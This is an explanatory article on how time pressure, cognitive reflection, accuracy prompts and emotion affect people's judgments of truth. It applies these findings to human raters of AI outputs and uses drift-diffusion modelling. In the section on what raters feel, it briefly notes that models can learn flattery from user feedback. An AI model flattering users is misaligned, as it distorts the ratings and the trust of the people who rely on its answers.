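If a time limit makes answers worse, a compulsory wait might make them better. Researchers at the University of Florence, the IMT School in Lucca and Ca' Foscari University in Venice tested both. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, gave 598 people six CRT puzzles. One group had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Another could not enter an answer until a minute had passed, and a third had no time rule. Converting the study's regression results into percentages gives these approximate figures:

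| Group | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| No time rule | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| One-minute wait | 49% | 39% | 12% |

On these puzzles, the wait helped about as much as the time limit harmed. Neither effect is certain, because each was only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for each person answering several puzzles, but the difference between the hurried and delayed groups was clear. People who missed the 30-second limit could still respond and stayed in the main analysis, so late answers are not a serious problem here.

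The hurried group gave the tempting wrong answer hardly more often than the group with no time rule. Nearly all of its extra mistakes were of other kinds, so the time limit did not simply make people follow their intuition. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that some people misread the question or became confused. This could matter for ratings because raters who misread an answer may make different mistakes, which partly average out over many ratings. Adding raters won't help when an answer tempts everyone into the same mistake.

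Even after a full minute's wait, about four in ten answers were the tempting wrong one. People can spend a forced delay waiting for the button to work instead of thinking. The researchers also report that waiting helped men and not women. This difference may well be chance, because the analysis was exploratory and a direct test of whether the wait affected men and women differently was not significant.

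Extra time is also unusually helpful for CRT puzzles, because everything needed to solve them is on the screen. With another minute, someone may notice that a $1.10 bat and a 10-cent ball would cost $1.20 together, not $1.10. A rater judging a medical claim may have nothing similar to work out, unless she can use the time to look something up.

### Choosing reflective raters, or making raters reflect

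A company that wants more careful ratings could hire people with high CRT scores, or it could change the work so that all its raters think more. The correlations between CRT scores and discrimination support only the first approach. Gawronski and colleagues point out that reflective people may check facts more often in daily life and therefore already know more when they see a headline. If that were the whole explanation, hiring them would help, but telling other people to slow down would not. The timed experiments suggest that thinking during the task also helps, but only a little.

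In the study by Hubeny and colleagues, the average d′ was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With a correlation of 0.30 between CRT score and d′, and assuming both are normally distributed, hiring only people from the top half of CRT scores would raise the average d′ by about 0.12. Shown a true headline beside a false one, these people would pick the true one about 67 times in 100, compared with 64 for an unselected group. The six-second limit in the experiment by Sultan and colleagues lowered d′ by 0.27, though with different headlines and participants. On these rough figures, a tight time limit could cancel the entire gain from hiring by CRT score.

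The CRT would also be an awkward hiring test. In the study by Bilancini and colleagues, people who had seen some of the puzzles before were more likely to solve them, and applicants for a paid job would have a reason to look them up. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores remained useful predictors after repeated exposure, but seeing the puzzles in surveys is different from deliberately preparing for them. Men also score higher than women on average. Two-thirds of Frederick's top scorers were men, and two-thirds of those who solved nothing were women, even though men and women did about equally well on the test of general ability. An employer who set a high pass mark would probably turn away more women, for a modest gain in accuracy.

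Where a company recruits raters may also matter. In the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, people from Mechanical Turk were considerably better at telling true from false than people from Lucid, another survey platform. The researchers suggest that attention to the task, experience with similar work and the platforms' quality controls could all contribute to the difference. An employer can improve a rater's experience and attention more easily than her CRT score.

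The headline studies cannot establish whether CRT scores predict how well people rate AI outputs. The link might be strong when an output contains a tempting mistake that a careful reader could find, such as a plausible but faulty calculation. It is probably weaker when spotting the error takes specialist knowledge, and weaker still for ratings of tone, where there may be no correct answer. A good test would give working raters the CRT, have them judge a mix of correct outputs and outputs with known errors, and compare the d′ of high and low scorers who know the subject equally well. It would also need to vary the time limit at random to show whether low scorers improve with more time.

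## Would reminding reviewers about accuracy help?

A reminder about accuracy would probably do little for a reviewer who has to say whether an answer is correct, because the question already brings accuracy to mind. It could do more for a rater who has to say which of two answers is "better" and might otherwise choose the friendlier or longer one. Psychologists have tested such reminders, which they call accuracy prompts, mainly on people deciding which news to share on social media. An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that makes people think about whether content is true. It doesn't reveal which stories are true, so it can only help people who can work that out themselves.

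### Sharing without believing

People are often willing to share news that they would call false if asked. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues showed 36 political headlines, half of them true, to about 1,000 Americans. Some participants, chosen at random, judged whether each headline was accurate. The others said whether they would consider sharing it. Nobody did both, so one answer could not influence the other.

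Participants who judged accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but those who decided what to share chose true headlines only 5.9 points more often. Politics affected their sharing choices more than accuracy did, as they chose headlines that suited their own side 19.3 points more often than headlines that didn't. For example, one false headline reported the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7 per cent of Republicans rated it as accurate, but 51.1 per cent would have considered sharing it.

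Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared with headlines about COVID-19, which Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to believe. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reported the same comparison with 853 people in March 2020. People's accuracy judgments differed by 0.66 standard deviations between true and false headlines, while their decisions about what to share differed by 0.12.

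Most participants in the political study also said that it was important to share only accurate news. On the inattention account, they meant it, but social media made them think about other things, such as pleasing their friends, instead of accuracy. There are two rival explanations. People may be confused and believe the false stories they share. Or they may know the stories are false and share them anyway, for example as trolls, a possibility discussed in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*. A neutral reminder should change what people share only if inattention is at least part of the cause.

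To estimate how much each cause contributes, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues had some of another 710 participants rate each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. This reduced sharing of false headlines by 51 per cent (95 per cent interval 38 to 62), and the researchers attribute that portion of the sharing to inattention. They attribute another 33 per cent to confusion, because people shared false headlines they had just rated as accurate, and 16 per cent to knowingly sharing falsehoods. The figure for inattention may be too high, because someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false might be embarrassed to say she would share it.

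### One headline to rate

A typical accuracy prompt is much weaker than a question about every headline. People in the prompted group rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline. This task is disguised as a pretest for another study, which makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers hope to find. Everyone then rates, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to share each of two or three dozen other headlines. The main outcome is sharing discernment, the average willingness to share true headlines minus the average for false ones.

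In the COVID-19 study of 856 Americans, a prompt of this kind multiplied sharing discernment by 2.8. In two experiments with political headlines, it roughly doubled discernment. Participants became less willing to share false headlines but were about as willing as before to share true ones. In a third political experiment, with 1,268 people, one group rated how funny the first headline was. That group shared no more discerningly than people who had rated nothing, so the benefit came from thinking about accuracy, not just from having an extra task.

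The prompts reduced sharing most for headlines that other people had found least believable. Across headlines, the correlation between believability and the effect of the prompt ranged from 0.61 to 0.76. This fits the inattention account, but it suggests that prompts would help less in AI review, because a language model's mistakes are often plausible. A reminder to consider accuracy won't help a rater who considers it and finds nothing wrong.

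Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues also sent a private message to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The message asked about the accuracy of one non-political headline. The researchers randomised the date each user received it, so they could compare users who had just received it with those who had not yet received it. Over the next 24 hours, the average quality of the news sources that users shared rose by 2.1 per cent, or by 4.8 per cent excluding days on which they would have tweeted nothing.

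This improvement came from retweets without comment. The message had no detectable effect on the quality of posts in which people added their own words, perhaps because writing had already made them think. If so, a prompt may help raters who only click a button more than those who must justify their choice in writing.

### Smaller effects on a second look

In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (2021), Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated the COVID-19 experiment with some newer headlines. They found no effect among their first 701 participants. Following a preregistered plan, they then recruited 882 more, and the combined data showed a small effect (p = 0.017). Testing twice raises the risk of a false positive, and they did not correct for this. The result would still be significant under the simplest correction, which halves the usual threshold of 0.05. However, a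 separate Bayesian analysis found the combined data only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it didn't.

Pennycook and Rand's group later pooled all 20 relevant American experiments it ran between 2017 and 2020. Because the group included its failures, selective publication can't have inflated the result, but the data come from a single team.

| Experiment | Participants | Gain in sharing discernment (on a 100-point scale) | Discernment with the prompt, relative to without |
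|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, COVID-19 | 856 | 3.9 | 2.8 times |
| Pennycook and colleagues, politics, first test | 727 | 5.3 | 2.0 times |
| Pennycook and colleagues, politics, second test | 780 | 6.5 | 2.4 times |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, COVID-19 | 1,583 | 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| The group's 20 experiments, pooled | 26,863 | 3.8 | 1.7 times |

The ratios in the last column look large because people start out almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones, so a gain of a few points can double the small gap between the two. In the pooled data, prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* found a similar reduction of 9.4 per cent in an experiment with more than 34,000 people.

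Prompts have smaller effects on social media itself. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial by Meta's researchers on 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, some users saw an average of 3.2 advertisements about accuracy in place of ordinary ones. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the first of these advertisements made them 2.6 per cent less likely to share any in the following hour. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks.

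It is unclear how quickly a prompt wears off. In the group's pooled experiments, the effect lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines, with at most a slight decline after the first few. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a borderline sign of decline (p = 0.052). The Facebook result suggests that the effect fades within weeks at most, but field results can depend heavily on the period researchers choose. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) examined Twitter data from a test of a different intervention, a video about emotional manipulation, and found significant effects in opposite directions for different time windows.

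Repeating a prompt might sustain its effect, unless people stop noticing it. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association says that nudges seem to become less effective with repeated exposure, though perhaps not all kinds do. Lin and colleagues describe a Twitter campaign that tried to avoid this by rotating 50 videos. Users in the target group saw about three a day for at least eight days. Across three experiments with people who had recently shared low-quality content, the campaign reduced such sharing by 3.7 per cent, and the effect showed no sign of weakening from day to day. A fourth experiment, with people who had not recently shared such content, found no benefit.

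A rater may judge more items in one shift than these participants saw in the whole experiment. The effect of a single reminder at the start of the day could therefore fade, and raters could soon stop reading a reminder that appears above every item. If a reminder is worth using, varying its wording might help.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether prompts work for American conservatives. In the first two political experiments by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues combined, the prompt improved discernment by 6.9 points among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans, although the difference between the parties could have been due to chance. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, a collaboration between researchers who disagreed on the question, pooled 21 studies with 27,828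 participants. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses of the data, but the size of the benefit depended on party when the prompt was a single headline to rate. So prompts seem to help people on both sides, though not always equally, and party is irrelevant to most of what raters judge.

False items may be much rarer in AI review than in these experiments, which could matter more. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* found that a prompt still worked when false items were less common. But its prompt was stronger than usual. It openly asked people to consider accuracy and told them that more than 80 per cent of American adults think it very important to share only accurate content.

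### Judging truth at first sight

Asking about truth early may also weaken the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more believable. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, tested whether this still happens if people judge a headline's truth the first time they see it. Participants rated 16 headlines for either how interesting or how truthful they were. Shortly afterwards, everyone rated the accuracy of those headlines and 16 new ones, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

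In the first experiment, with 172 people, repetition increased belief only among those who had rated interest, but the difference between the groups could have been chance. The second experiment, with 403 people and only political headlines, gave a clearer result. These are the average accuracy ratings:

| First task | False, new | False, repeated | True, new | True, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
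| Rated interest | 2.07 | 2.28 | 2.75 | 2.90 |
| Rated truthfulness | 2.17 | 2.18 | 2.72 | 2.79 |

Repetition raised belief in false headlines by 0.21 points among people who had first rated headlines for interest, but by only 0.01 points among those who had first rated them for truthfulness. Repetition also made true headlines more believable, so it mainly shifted response bias, and rating truthfulness first largely prevented that shift.

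Raters who score answers only for style may become familiar with a repeated false claim without questioning it. Asking them whether the claim is true when they first see it could make them less likely to accept it later, but perhaps only if they know the subject. In earlier experiments by Brashier and colleagues, which Calvillo and Smelter summarise, judging truth first eliminated the effect of repetition only when people knew enough to recognise the false statements. Participants also gave their second ratings in the same session, so the experiments don't show whether the protection would last until the next day.

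The ratings of new headlines are less encouraging for accuracy prompts. People who had just judged the truth of 16 headlines had received a far stronger reminder than any ordinary prompt. If thinking about accuracy improves later judgments of accuracy, they should have been better than people who had rated interest at telling new true headlines from new false ones. Neither group was consistently better. In the first experiment, the accuracy group rated new true headlines 0.49 points above new false ones, compared with 0.42 for the interest group. In the second, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.68. Calvillo and Smelter did not design their experiments to make this comparison, but the result fits the idea that a direct question about accuracy is enough of a reminder by itself.

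### "Is it correct?" and "Which is better?"

A reviewer who has to say whether an answer is correct is in much the same position as the people who judged headlines for accuracy. She may fail because she lacks knowledge or time, and a reminder doesn't give her either. Other interventions might help her more. *Combating misinformation*, a study of 33,233 Americans, compared nine interventions, including accuracy prompts, digital literacy tips and debunking. It found that a wide variety of them can improve both people's judgments of accuracy and their decisions about sharing. Tips and debunking can teach people something new, such as how to recognise a doubtful source, whereas an accuracy prompt only redirects their attention.

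A rater choosing the "better" of two answers is more like someone deciding what to share. She weighs several qualities, and she can see tone and length at a glance, while an error may take minutes to find. A simple model shows when a reminder could help her. Suppose one answer is correct and the other is wrong, and she thinks about accuracy in a proportion *a* of such comparisons. In those, she picks the correct answer with probability *p*. Otherwise she goes by style, which favours the correct answer half the time. Overall, she picks the correct answer with probability *ap* + (1 − *a*)/2.

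If a reminder raises *a* from 0.6 to 0.8, a reviewer who is good at spotting errors, with a *p* of 0.9, goes from 74 correct choices in 100 to 82. If her *p* is only 0.6, she goes from 56 to 58. The reminder would help more if the wrong answers tended to be better written, as they may be when a model's mistakes are worded confidently. If the form already asked which answer was more accurate, *a* would be close to 1 and the reminder would add almost nothing.

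A tight deadline could affect both *a* and *p*. A hurried rater may be more likely to judge by style, which leaves more room for a reminder to raise *a*. But she also has less time to find the error once she starts looking, so *p* would fall and each extra moment of attention would achieve less.

The comparison with sharing on social media has limits. People scrolling through a feed are thinking about friends and "likes", and nobody has told them to check facts. Raters often have guidelines that list accuracy among the criteria, so they probably already think about it more. When they neglect it, the guidelines may be the reason. Google's rules, for example, let Bard's raters judge helpfulness without a rigorous fact check. A reminder about accuracy would have contradicted that rule, and changing the rule would have been the more obvious remedy.

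Raters may also be right to consider things besides accuracy. A reader can decline to share a true headline because it is dull, so not all of the 50-point difference between judging accuracy and deciding what to share was a mistake. Similarly, a company may want its raters to prefer a clear answer with a trivial error to a fully accurate one that readers can't follow. An accuracy prompt would push raters away from that preference without specifying how much weight to give accuracy.

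If a company wants accuracy to count for more, asking about it on every item will probably work better than a reminder. In the experiments on political news, having people rate each headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it cut the sharing of false headlines by about half, while a single prompt typically cut it by about a tenth. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, acknowledges that the order of its questions may have made people more attentive to accuracy. A rating form could likewise ask about accuracy before the overall choice. This would not help a rater who cannot find the error, since she would call the wrong answer accurate and then prefer it.

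## Does emotional arousal make people worse judges of truth?

It might, but the evidence is much weaker than for time pressure. Researchers can randomly assign deadlines and measure the effect, but emotions are harder to assign, so many studies only compare people who happened to feel more emotion with people who happened to feel less. The experiments described below found that emotion had little or no effect on people's ability to tell true from false.

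Arousal means how worked up a person is, whether or not the feeling is pleasant. Excitement and rage are both high in arousal, while contentment and gloom are both low. The usual theory is that a highly aroused person goes with her first reaction instead of deliberating. The source of the feeling also matters. A bad mood that a reviewer brings to work has nothing to do with whether an output is true, but if the output itself upsets her, her reaction may depend on whether she believes it.

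### Moods, and advice to follow them

In the first study in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), 409 people rated how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment, then rated the accuracy of 20 political headlines from 1 to 4. People with stronger feelings believed false headlines more, but believed true headlines about as much as everyone else did. The predicted rating of a false headline was 1.50 for people with the weakest negative feelings and 2.45 for those with the strongest. For positive feelings, the corresponding ratings were 1.34 and 1.96.

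Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will report middling emotions and give false headlines middling ratings, both higher than average. The researchers reply that if carelessness explained everything, people who reported feeling "attentive" or "alert" would also have judged worse, and they did not. But most people probably feel fairly alert during a survey, in which case random clicking wouldn't raise those scores.

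*Emotions in misinformation studies* (Lühring, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test of 422 people in Austria, using 24 news items about COVID-19. The researchers found no link between mood and the ability to tell true items from false ones. They also estimated each person's arousal, weighting the answer for each emotion by how arousing that emotion usually is, and again found no link. This measure is crude, since even feeling "relaxed" adds a little to the total. Participants also reported their emotions over the past few days instead of at the present moment, a difference the researchers noticed only afterwards. Still, the researchers had registered their predictions in advance, whereas the American mood study was exploratory, so their result deserves at least as much weight.

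Martel and colleagues then ran four experiments with 3,884 people. They told some participants to judge headlines by emotion rather than reason, and others to do the opposite. Three of the experiments also had a control group that received neither instruction. These are the approximate average ratings, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), calculated from the researchers' regression results:

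| Instruction | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 | 1.21 |
| None | 2.20 | 3.51 | 1.31 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 | 1.32 |

Instructions to rely on emotion increased belief in false headlines and shrank the gap between belief in true and false headlines by about 8 per cent, compared with a quarter in the Konstanz study of time pressure when the text vanished after seven seconds. The evidence that the instructions affected the gap was also weak (p = 0.069 for the three groups together). In the fourth experiment, with 1,175 people from the survey platform Lucid, the instructions had no detectable effect, perhaps because fewer people followed them. In the other experiments, some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

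The advice to use reason did not help. People in the control group already reported relying heavily on reason, at 3.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.14 among those told to do so. Telling raters to stay rational may be as redundant as reminding them about accuracy on a form that already asks about it. The experiments also provide little evidence about arousal itself, because the instructions told people to follow their feelings without making those feelings stronger.

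### Reactions to a headline

Rosenzweig, Bago and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,341 Facebook users in Nigeria in April 2020 for *Happiness and surprise are associated with worse truth discernment of COVID-19 headlines*. Each person saw five true and five false headlines about the pandemic. For each headline, they said whether it described a real event and picked emojis to show how it made them feel. Seventy per cent of them believed most of the false headlines.

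People were more likely to believe a headline, true or false, if they felt some emotion about it, and the increase was larger for false headlines. Happiness followed this pattern. Surprise was linked to more belief in false headlines and less belief in true ones. Anger, fear, sadness and disgust had no clear link with the ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, used the same method with 998 people and American political headlines. People reported an emotion 69 per cent of the time, about equally often for true and false headlines. Compared with when they reported none, their odds of believing a headline were about 3.3 times as high for true headlines and 4.2 times as high for false ones. This is mostly a difference in response bias, since people who reported an emotion were much readier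 to call any headline true. The difference in discrimination, meaning how well they told true headlines from false ones, was small by comparison. The researchers add that this difference may be exaggerated, because belief in true headlines was already high and had less room to rise.

### Does the feeling cause the belief?

Neither survey can show whether emotion made people believe headlines or believing the headlines made them emotional. News of a cure pleases people who believe it and leaves most others unmoved. Suppose that 60 of 100 readers believe a false report of a cure, and that 30 of them feel happy, along with 4 of the 40 who doubt it. Then 30 of the 34 happy readers believe the report (88 per cent), compared with 30 of the other 66 (45 per cent). Happiness seems to make readers about twice as likely to believe the report, although in this example it has no effect on belief. If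 the false headlines also contain more good news than the true ones, happy readers will look worse at telling true from false.

Both teams randomized whether people answered the question about emotion or belief first, and the order made no clear difference to the results. This doesn't establish whether the emotion or the belief came first, because readers can make up their minds about a headline before they answer anything.

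The Austrian study has better evidence that belief can come before emotion. Participants were angrier after false items than after true ones, and many also wrote down their first thoughts. They used words such as "nonsense", "fake" and "bullshit" more often after false items, so many were apparently angry because they had spotted the falsehood. The people best and worst at telling true from false were both angrier at false items than people in between. People with more misconceptions about COVID-19 were angrier at true items.

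This may be why findings about particular emotions disagree so much. The table shows how each feeling was related to telling true from false:

| Study | Feeling measured | Anger or hostility | Happiness or other positive feeling | Fear or anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martel and colleagues | Mood now | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Lühring and colleagues | Mood in past few days | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
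| Rosenzweig and colleagues | Reaction to item | No clear link | Worse | No clear link |
| Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues | Reaction to item | Better, for headlines against one's politics | Worse, for headlines against one's politics | No clear link |
| Lühring and colleagues | Reaction to item | Strongest in the best and worst judges | Better | Worse |

The Austrian participants probably enjoyed the true items because many of these items described the benefits of vaccines, which nearly all the participants supported. A more recent study adds to the disagreement. *Negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* (Dolan, 2026) linked anger and sadness to more trust in such statements, whereas angry readers in Nigeria had been less inclined to believe what they read.

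If strong feelings cause mistakes, calming people down should prevent some of them. Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues tested this with 1,007 people. They asked one group to take a detached attitude and feel less emotion, and another to hide any feelings so that an onlooker would notice nothing. Neither group did clearly better than a control group in the planned analysis, but an unplanned comparison suggested that hiding feelings helped a little. The researchers tested that instruction again in two larger experiments, each with about 3,000 people. It had no effect in either, even when it appeared above every headline and the headlines were especially emotional. Pooling the relevant groups, 6,702 people in total, did not change the result.

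This counts against the idea that emotion causes the errors, though less than it would appear from the numbers. People told to hide their anger can still feel it. Only 338 people received the instruction to feel less emotion, which tests the theory more directly. The researchers also did not check whether either instruction changed what people felt.

### The same claim in stronger words

Another approach is to change only a claim's wording. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared calm and emotional versions of the same false claims. In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, participants who had not seen a fact-check believed the emotional versions less. The team then reanalysed data from 509 people who had judged both true and false headlines, and found that emotional wording lowered belief in the false ones more, so people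 told the two apart better. Pennycook and Rand, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in 2020 that relying on emotion promotes false beliefs. The two findings are compatible, because emotional language can make readers suspicious without making them rely on their feelings.

People's initial suspicion of shocking headlines may not last. PsyPost's *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* describes research in which people doubted the claims at first but later came to believe them.

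For reviewers of AI outputs, a lack of loaded language may be a bigger problem than its presence. Chatbots often write in an even, helpful tone whether or not they are right, so their false claims often lack one of the signs that make readers suspicious.

### Emotion under a deadline

A memory experiment with about 60 students in London suggests that rushing and strong emotion do not make each other worse, even though both supposedly cut deliberation short. In *Emotional false memories*, Cooper and Shah (2024) showed the students 12 lists of related words, half of them on negative themes. Each list was built around a word that did not appear in it, such as "thief" or "chair". The students later had to say which words they had seen. Half the students had unlimited time, and the rest had 750 milliseconds for each word.

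Students without a time limit falsely remembered more of the missing negative words than of the missing neutral ones. Their response bias also shifted, making them more willing to say yes to a negative word. Both differences disappeared under the time limit, but the hurried students were worse at telling words they had seen from unrelated new ones, whether the words were negative or neutral.

Cooper and Shah suggest that people need time to adjust how much evidence they demand. If the same is true of reviewers, slowing them down could help them tell true answers from false ones but still leave them with an emotional bias. However, recognising single words is very different from judging a chatbot's answer. The study was also small, and it counted late answers as failures to recognise a word, so some of the apparent harm may only reflect slower responses.

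Anger may also make people hurry of their own accord. Dolan (2026), in *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*, reports an experiment in which 63 Chinese students wrote about a memory that infuriated them, then decided whether to share true and false headlines. Anger reduced how much evidence they wanted before deciding, so they decided faster, but it did not change their ability to tell true from false. However, what they chose to share is a poor guide to what they believed.

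Some of the link between anger and misinformation may reflect lasting differences between people. Lühring's conference slides, *The temporal nature of emotions and misinformation*, summarise tweets from about 29,000 Austrian users. Users who generally expressed more anger were more likely to share untrustworthy news, but what they expressed just before sharing did not predict it. If raters are similar, a break to cool off may do little to improve their accuracy.

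### What raters feel

Some raters work with upsetting material. Bansal (2025) interviewed Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer who rates Gemini's outputs, for The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. At first Sawyer flagged violent and sexual material occasionally, but eventually she did nothing else. She had dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, and says the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks. Her employer offered no mental health support. Her distress is reason enough to change the job, but her account doesn't show whether her ratings became less accurate.

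The headline studies are a poor guide here because such raters are often applying a rule, not judging whether a claim is true. Sawyer said from early 2025 the model could repeat a racial slur if the user had written it first, but could not introduce one itself. Google said its hate-speech policies had not changed. Under such a rule, a rater may have to approve an answer that disgusts her. If she follows her feelings, she will reject too much, which is a response bias. She could also become so used to the material that she approves too much.

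A rater's feelings can also make her more careful. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, another rater whom Bansal interviewed, had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. The task haunted her, and she imagined a newly diagnosed patient searching for what she was editing. Imagining that patient gives a rater a strong motive to check everything twice, if she has time, but a supervisor had told Jackson-Artis to "just get the numbers done".

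In ordinary ratings, flattery is a more likely source of error than horror. Models can learn to flatter from users' feedback, and praise is pleasant to read. If that pleasure makes a rater more lenient towards the flattering answer, comparing it with a plain one will not cancel out the error. The Nigerian finding about happiness is consistent with this, but people may simply be pleased by what they already believe. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for alarming answers. In Austria, people who felt anxious after a false item were more likely to rate it as accurate, perhaps because a health warning is frightening only if you believe it. To test whether the feeling itself misleads raters, researchers could add a compliment or a frightening phrase to randomly chosen answers without changing the facts.

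Stress from the timer is hard to separate from the lack of time because a deadline usually brings both, although the experiment on flattering self-descriptions suggests that a deadline can affect even people who finish early. To isolate stress in AI review, researchers could give all raters more time than they need and show a countdown to half of them. If the raters who saw the countdown judged less accurately, hiding it might recover some accuracy without adding time. Rushed raters would need more time if the countdown made no difference.

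## When does more time make a judgement more accurate?

More time makes a judgement more accurate when the evidence a reviewer takes in points, on balance, to the right answer. If she lacks the knowledge to judge the output, extra time makes no difference. If the output's argument misleads her, extra time makes her more likely to be wrong. All three cases follow from the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 and psychologists now widely use to study quick choices between two options.

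Psychologists traditionally analysed speed and accuracy separately, according to *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling*. This can be misleading because people become less accurate when they decide faster on the same task, which is called the speed–accuracy trade-off. Someone who is quick and makes many mistakes may be just as good at the task as someone who is slow and makes few. The model uses both measures to separate how good a person's evidence is from how much of it she waits for before deciding.

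### Drift and threshold

A reviewer deciding whether an output is correct gathers evidence as she considers it, some pointing to the right verdict and some to the wrong one. The model represents this evidence as a running total that starts at zero. Random noise pushes the total up and down, but on average it moves towards the right verdict by an amount *v* per unit of time, called the drift rate. The drift rate depends on how hard the output is to judge and on what the reviewer knows.

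She gives the right verdict if the total reaches *a* first, and the wrong one if it reaches −*a* first. The number *a* is her threshold, or how much evidence she wants before deciding. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, two formulas follow:

- Chance of a right verdict = 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*))
- Mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*), or *a*² if *v* is zero

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The units of time are arbitrary, so only comparisons between times are meaningful.

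A reviewer with a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time and takes 3.05 units of time on average. If a deadline makes her lower the threshold to 1, her average time falls to 0.92 units and her accuracy to 73 per cent. Raising the threshold has diminishing returns. At a threshold of 3, she would be right 95 per cent of the time but take 5.43 units, so the extra 2.4 units would improve her accuracy by only 7 percentage points.

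The example also suggests one way time pressure could have lowered d′ in the headline experiments. If this reviewer is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, lowering her threshold from 2 to 1 cuts her d′ from about 2.4 to 1.2, even though her drift rate stays the same. Hurried people may therefore have understood the headlines just as well but stopped thinking sooner.

### Ignorance and misleading arguments

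The result is different when the evidence doesn't point to the right answer. The table applies the same two thresholds to three kinds of output:

| What the evidence does | Drift rate | Accuracy, threshold 1 | Mean time | Accuracy, threshold 2 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to the right verdict | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Points neither way | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 4.00 |
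| Points to the wrong verdict | −0.25 | 38% | 0.98 | 27% | 3.70 |

A drift rate of zero describes a layperson judging an answer about astrophysics without being able to look anything up. She is only guessing, however long she takes. She is also the slowest of the three, because only noise moves her towards a decision. A company that treats long review times as a sign of careful work could therefore be rewarding reviewers who are guessing.

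A drift rate below zero describes a reviewer misled by the output, perhaps by a fluent explanation that hides a false step. More evidence tends to make her more confident in the wrong verdict, so her accuracy drops from 38 to 27 per cent when she raises her threshold. Experiments with misleading AI answers can test whether this happens in practice. Online searches had a similar effect on some people in experiments by Aslett and colleagues.

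A real batch probably contains all three kinds of output. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs have a drift rate of 0.5, 20 have a drift rate of zero and 20 mislead the reviewer, with a drift rate of −0.25. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the number of right verdicts from about 61 to 68, but the work takes three and a half times as long. The reviewer spends nearly half of that time on the 40 outputs for which more time doesn't help or makes the verdict less accurate, and gets more of the misleading outputs wrong despite the overall gain.

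Better evidence can improve accuracy much more than extra time can. If a check such as running the program raised the misled reviewer's drift rate from −0.25 to 0.5, she would be right 73 per cent of the time even with the lower threshold.

### Expecting the output to be correct

So far, the running total has started halfway between the two thresholds. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* explains that this starting point means the person has no bias towards either response before seeing the item. A reviewer who has come to expect good outputs would start closer to the "correct" threshold.

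Suppose her expectation starts her 0.5 units closer to approval, and the evidence moves her towards the right verdict at a drift rate of 0.5, whether the output is correct or wrong. With a threshold of 2, she approves 94 per cent of the correct outputs and 21 per cent of the wrong ones. If she lowers the threshold to 1, she approves 90 per cent of the correct outputs and 54 per cent of the wrong ones. The same expectation has more influence at the lower threshold because it takes her half of the way to approval instead of a quarter.

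When most outputs are correct, haste could therefore mainly raise the false positive rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that reviewers approve. A manager who checked only how many correct outputs reviewers approved would hardly notice the increase.

### What hurrying changes

These examples assume that hurrying lowers the threshold without changing the drift rate. *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia* supports this assumption. The researchers told people with and without Parkinson's disease to be fast or accurate, and fitted the model to their choices and response times. Instructions to be fast lowered their thresholds but had no detectable effect on their drift rates.

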